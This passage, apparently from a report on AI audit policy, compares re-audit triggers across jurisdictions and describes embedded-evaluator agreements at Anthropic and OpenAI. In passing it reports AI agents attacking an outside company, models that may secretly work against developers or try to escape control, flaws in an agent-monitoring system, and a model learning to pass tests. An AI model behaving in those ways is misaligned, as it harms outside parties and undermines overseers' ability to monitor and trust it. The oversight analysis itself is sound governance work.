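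Two other California rules could help an auditor who later repeats the work. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years, and their reports must describe any important gaps in their access. With such records, Facchini might have been able to tell which model answered in September 2025. But the law doesn't require auditors to give these records to their successors.

### Three changes under each rule

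The next table applies each rule to the kind of system it covers. It leaves out California, whose law has no rule on when to repeat an audit.

| Rule | New system prompt | Silent change in serving | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | No new audit until the year is over | No new audit until the year is over | No new audit until the year is over |
| FDA | New application if the prompt could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the plan covers it | An accidental fault is not a planned change, so the maker has to find and correct it | Allowed within the limits of an authorised plan |
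| EU, high-risk systems | New assessment if the prompt was unplanned and affects compliance or alters the purpose | Possibly a new assessment, once the provider notices | Exempt if the provider specified the changes in the initial assessment |
| EU code of practice | Update of the safety report before release if the prompt materially undermines the justification | Update after the developer learns of a material effect | Update after a material change, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
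| Illinois | New published report if the developer's criteria classify the change as substantial | Probably nothing until the next annual audit | Depends on the developer's criteria |

Suppose a vendor instructs its hiring tool to prefer applicants without gaps in their employment. The change takes a minute, but it could lower the selection rate for women who have taken time off to care for children. In New York City, the published impact ratio may be wrong for the rest of the year. In the EU, the vendor would have to decide whether the new instruction affects compliance, and deciding that it doesn't would save the vendor work. Event triggers generally leave this first decision to the company.

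An event trigger has no effect on a silent change until the company notices the change, and Anthropic took 42 days to find and repair its routing fault. A calendar trigger doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but an auditor who tests on one random day a year would have only a 12% chance of testing during a 42-day fault.

New York's use of past decisions partly avoids this problem. The data include the tool's real decisions about applicants, with the effects of any faults, and the tool made them before the audit, so it could not have detected that it was being tested. But a year's average can hide a short fault. If a tool normally selects 48% of both men and women, and a fault halves the rate for women for 42 days, their impact ratio during the fault is 0.50. With applications spread evenly over the year, the audit would report 0.94. An auditor who calculated the ratio for each month would be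 much more likely to notice the fault, but the rules don't require that.

No rule in the table uses measured drift as a trigger. A regulator could require a new check whenever outside monitoring, such as log-probability tracking, detects a lasting change. The company would then no longer decide alone whether an updated system needs to be checked again.

### Systems that learn while people use them

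These triggers are simplest to apply when a developer releases distinct versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses continual learning, in which a model's weights change in response to its users. Looking up earlier conversations does not count as continual learning, because it leaves the weights unchanged. In January 2026, the initiative considered continual learning still some way off for the most capable models.

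The post describes how such a model might lose its refusals without an attack. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less. Suppose a chatbot answers 4% of harmful requests at its audit, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The rate exceeds the 5% limit after 11 weeks and reaches 9.2% after a year. If the developer compares each week's version only with the previous one, it may never find a substantial modification.

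The initiative proposes several remedies, including a drift bound, which limits how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested and requires a new evaluation if it goes further. In the example, the model would reach a bound of half a percentage point after five weeks. A drift bound works only if somebody keeps measuring the right property. The initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, but acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

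Article 43 of the EU AI Act has a rule specifically for systems that continue to learn, so the initiative is only partly fair in including the Act among the frameworks that assume a clear line between development and use. The rule can work much like a drift bound if the provider documents a narrow range of permitted performance, but a company that documents only a vague intention to improve could try to pass off almost any drift as planned. An FDA plan offers more protection because the FDA reviews the limits, whereas most EU providers assess their own.

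Continual learning also makes re-testing riskier, because the model may learn from the auditor's questions and could become better at passing the test without becoming safer. The auditor can avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but then needs evidence that the copy matches what users are getting that day.

### Surprise tests and hidden questions

None of these rules requires an auditor to test an AI system without notice. In New York and Illinois, the company arranges its own audit, so it knows roughly when it will happen. EU market authorities can inspect companies unannounced, but the AI Act sets no minimum number of such visits, unlike the EU's rules for medical devices. Under California's register, the auditor and client decide the timing.

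The rules don't require test questions to be hidden from the developer either. New York's use of historical data comes closest in one respect, because the data come from real applicants and no vendor could have trained its tool on them before those people applied. But the vendor or employer supplies the data and could leave out an unfavourable month. The auditor must explain any such omission in the published summary, but she may not know about it. The city could reduce this risk by having the auditor draw the sample herself from the tool's complete records.

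## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

These laws mostly let companies decide who examines their systems, and the compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. In September 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

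On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could arguably keep its promise by inviting an evaluator of its choice for a week, so the terms of each company's own agreements matter more than the accord.

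### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic appointed its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work of testing Anthropic's models and safeguards, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's but says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

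On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced more specific terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

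METR has the highest of three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it also reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

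METR has already used confidential material to check one of Anthropic's public claims. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two, and they still can't check METR's conclusion because most of the evidence remains secret.

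### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
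| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Access to model internals |

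Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which the two organizations hope to follow with about eight more weeks in early 2027. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess the company's monitoring systems, if the two can settle the scope.

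Publication rules differ by evaluator. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research also agreed to publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo Research needs either OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log before it can publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against a misunderstood remark, but it also lets the company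 keep an accurate one out of the report if no other evidence establishes it.

Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they can interview. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research, citing security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed. Thezvi adds that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still considers the pilots worthwhile, and they are clearly better than testing a model only from outside.

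### Trade secrets and commercial ties

The companies limit access mainly because they fear losing trade secrets. An evaluator who watches a model in training may learn techniques that a rival would pay for. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Protecting secrets can conflict with assessing risk, because the training details a company wants to keep secret may also explain why its model misbehaves.

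That person and another said that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said its established evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports. Anthropic's position seems to have shifted in METR's favour. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can only require redactions.

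In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. The letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Accenture doesn't meet that last condition. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture published a damning report about Claude, it could lose sales of its own services as well as an evaluation contract. It therefore has more reason to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat, who stood to lose only the audit work. NPR found that neither company mentioned the conflict in its press release. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since OpenAI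 reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

Evaluators who take no money from AI companies can also have reasons for restraint. METR says it accepts no payment from them, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing, and it acknowledges that this and its work with unreleased models encourage a cordial relationship. In the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents attacked an outside company in July. OpenAI first offered two days on site and later extended this to six days over three visits. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

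### Four levels of assurance

The terms of an evaluator's agreement with an AI company determine what the evaluator can honestly conclude. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor examines more and relies less on what the company tells her.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | How a particular system behaves, if the company's information is correct | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier developers |
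| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more confidential evidence and less reliance on its statements | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same across the full range of systems and risks, with fewer assumptions, though she can't exclude serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived her in any way that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

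At AAL-1, the auditor can report that the version of the chatbot she received answered 4% of her harmful requests, but she has to trust the company that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, she could read the release records to see who may relax the filter and what checks they have to make. She would need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had tightened the filter for the week of her test and doctored the records to match.

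By this standard, METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than any of OpenAI's four pilots. Each pilot covers one part of OpenAI's work, using material that OpenAI mostly selects. Even together, the pilots don't assess the whole company, because a problem may lie in an area that none of them covers.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically when one of its stated assumptions no longer holds. They combine three kinds of monitoring to detect when that happens. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated checks would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as filter settings or the model's answers.

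In the chatbot example, the certificate might state that the 4% holds only for a named model and filter version. If automated monitoring detected a new filter, the certificate would lapse the same day, even if nobody knew whether the new filter was better or worse. The company would then have a reason to ask for a prompt re-test. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, the old result stays valid until its year is up. The scheme's weakness is that harmless changes might make a certificate lapse every few weeks.

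### Timing an embedded assessment

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for outside evaluators who stay inside AI companies. They describe four options for timing: the developer invites evaluators whenever it likes, the two sides agree on regular dates, an event such as an incident triggers a visit, or the evaluators arrive unannounced.

A developer that chooses the date of a review can choose a quiet month. If reviews happen on regular dates, the developer can prepare for them, as American nursing homes do when an inspection is due. A review triggered by an event comes too late to prevent that event, and if the event is an internal incident, the review usually depends on the developer reporting it. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but each one covers only a few days.

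Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Evaluators who are always present can follow a model through training, pursue an unexpected finding, and check whether a repair still works months later. Where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, Charnock and colleagues would accept, only as a stopgap, regular visits of flexible length and follow-ups after important events. Of the 2026 agreements, Anthropic's with METR comes closest to their recommendation. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce have fixed lengths.

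The evidence that embedded assessments find real faults is encouraging but limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. A single case can't show how often such assessments succeed or what a longer one would have found.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several objections to hosting evaluators on site. Evaluators may see secrets unrelated to their task, so the company may want to vet them, supervise them, keep them away from other projects and limit what they take home. Their findings could expose the company to lawsuits or embarrassment. Hosting them also takes employees' time and can slow or displace other work. For instance, testing a model partway through training may require computing power that the training run would otherwise use.

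These objections apply most strongly to surprise visits by strangers, because vetting and secure workspaces take time to arrange. The company could make those arrangements once for a named team, then let the team choose when to visit. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest agreeing on access and legal terms in advance and appointing a company liaison, which would also speed up the response to an incident.

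They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined secrets, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody acted on them. A quarterly report can be three months old before the next one appears, so the continuous checks that Brundage and colleagues propose would still be necessary.

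### Dates, evaluators and tests under the agreements

A developer still largely controls when outsiders test a new model, because it decides when the model is ready and when to release it. SecureBio had eight days to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four (six days including the weekend) and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

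Embedded evaluators can partly make up for this by reading records. If an evaluator asks in November for a log of what an AI agent did in June, the company can no longer prepare the agent's behaviour, and the agent had no test questions to recognise. Apollo Research plans to use such records to check whether models have tried to escape control during OpenAI's internal use. The company could still hand over incomplete logs, by accident or on purpose, so direct access to its systems is better than a selection of files.

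In all these agreements, the company chose the evaluator. Nobody assigns evaluators at random, as Gujarat does with its pollution auditors, and OpenAI decides whether to invite the same organisation back after a fixed-term pilot. Anthropic's tiers would also work against rotation. If METR had to be replaced after a few years, its successor would be a newcomer, and newcomers at Anthropic need approval for their reports. The company could have a practical reason for this, since inexperienced evaluators are more likely to misread their findings. But in other fields the evaluators least familiar with a company tend to be the strictest, and at Anthropic they would have the least freedom to publish.

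Using several evaluators at once offers some of the same protection. If METR overlooked a fault at Anthropic, Accenture might find it, and each would know that the other could catch what it missed. Banning evaluators from working inside two developers at once would limit this, because few organisations have the necessary skills.

Keeping test questions secret is harder inside the company than outside it. METR's team uses computers that Anthropic supplied, and an employee who sits beside an evaluator to protect trade secrets can also see her questions. Transluce isn't bringing a hidden test, because its task is to judge the tests OpenAI wrote. A promise not to train on the questions would be as hard to check as the one OpenAI gave Epoch AI. The evaluator could hold back a second set of questions and send them later through an ordinary customer account, but this would work only for models the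 public can use.

### A public evaluator without a right of access

The UK's AI Security Institute gets its funding from the British government, so like METR, it doesn't depend on AI companies for income. It has usually tested new models before release, but only because the companies let it.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although similar American bodies had taken part. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

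On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro. The institute had, however, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month.

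The institute could test Claude Opus 5.5 after its release like any other customer, but by then any dangerous fault would already have reached the public. Mythos 5.1 would be harder to test because Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. If a later version behaves worse than one the institute tested before September, the gap may also leave the institute unable to tell which release introduced the fault.
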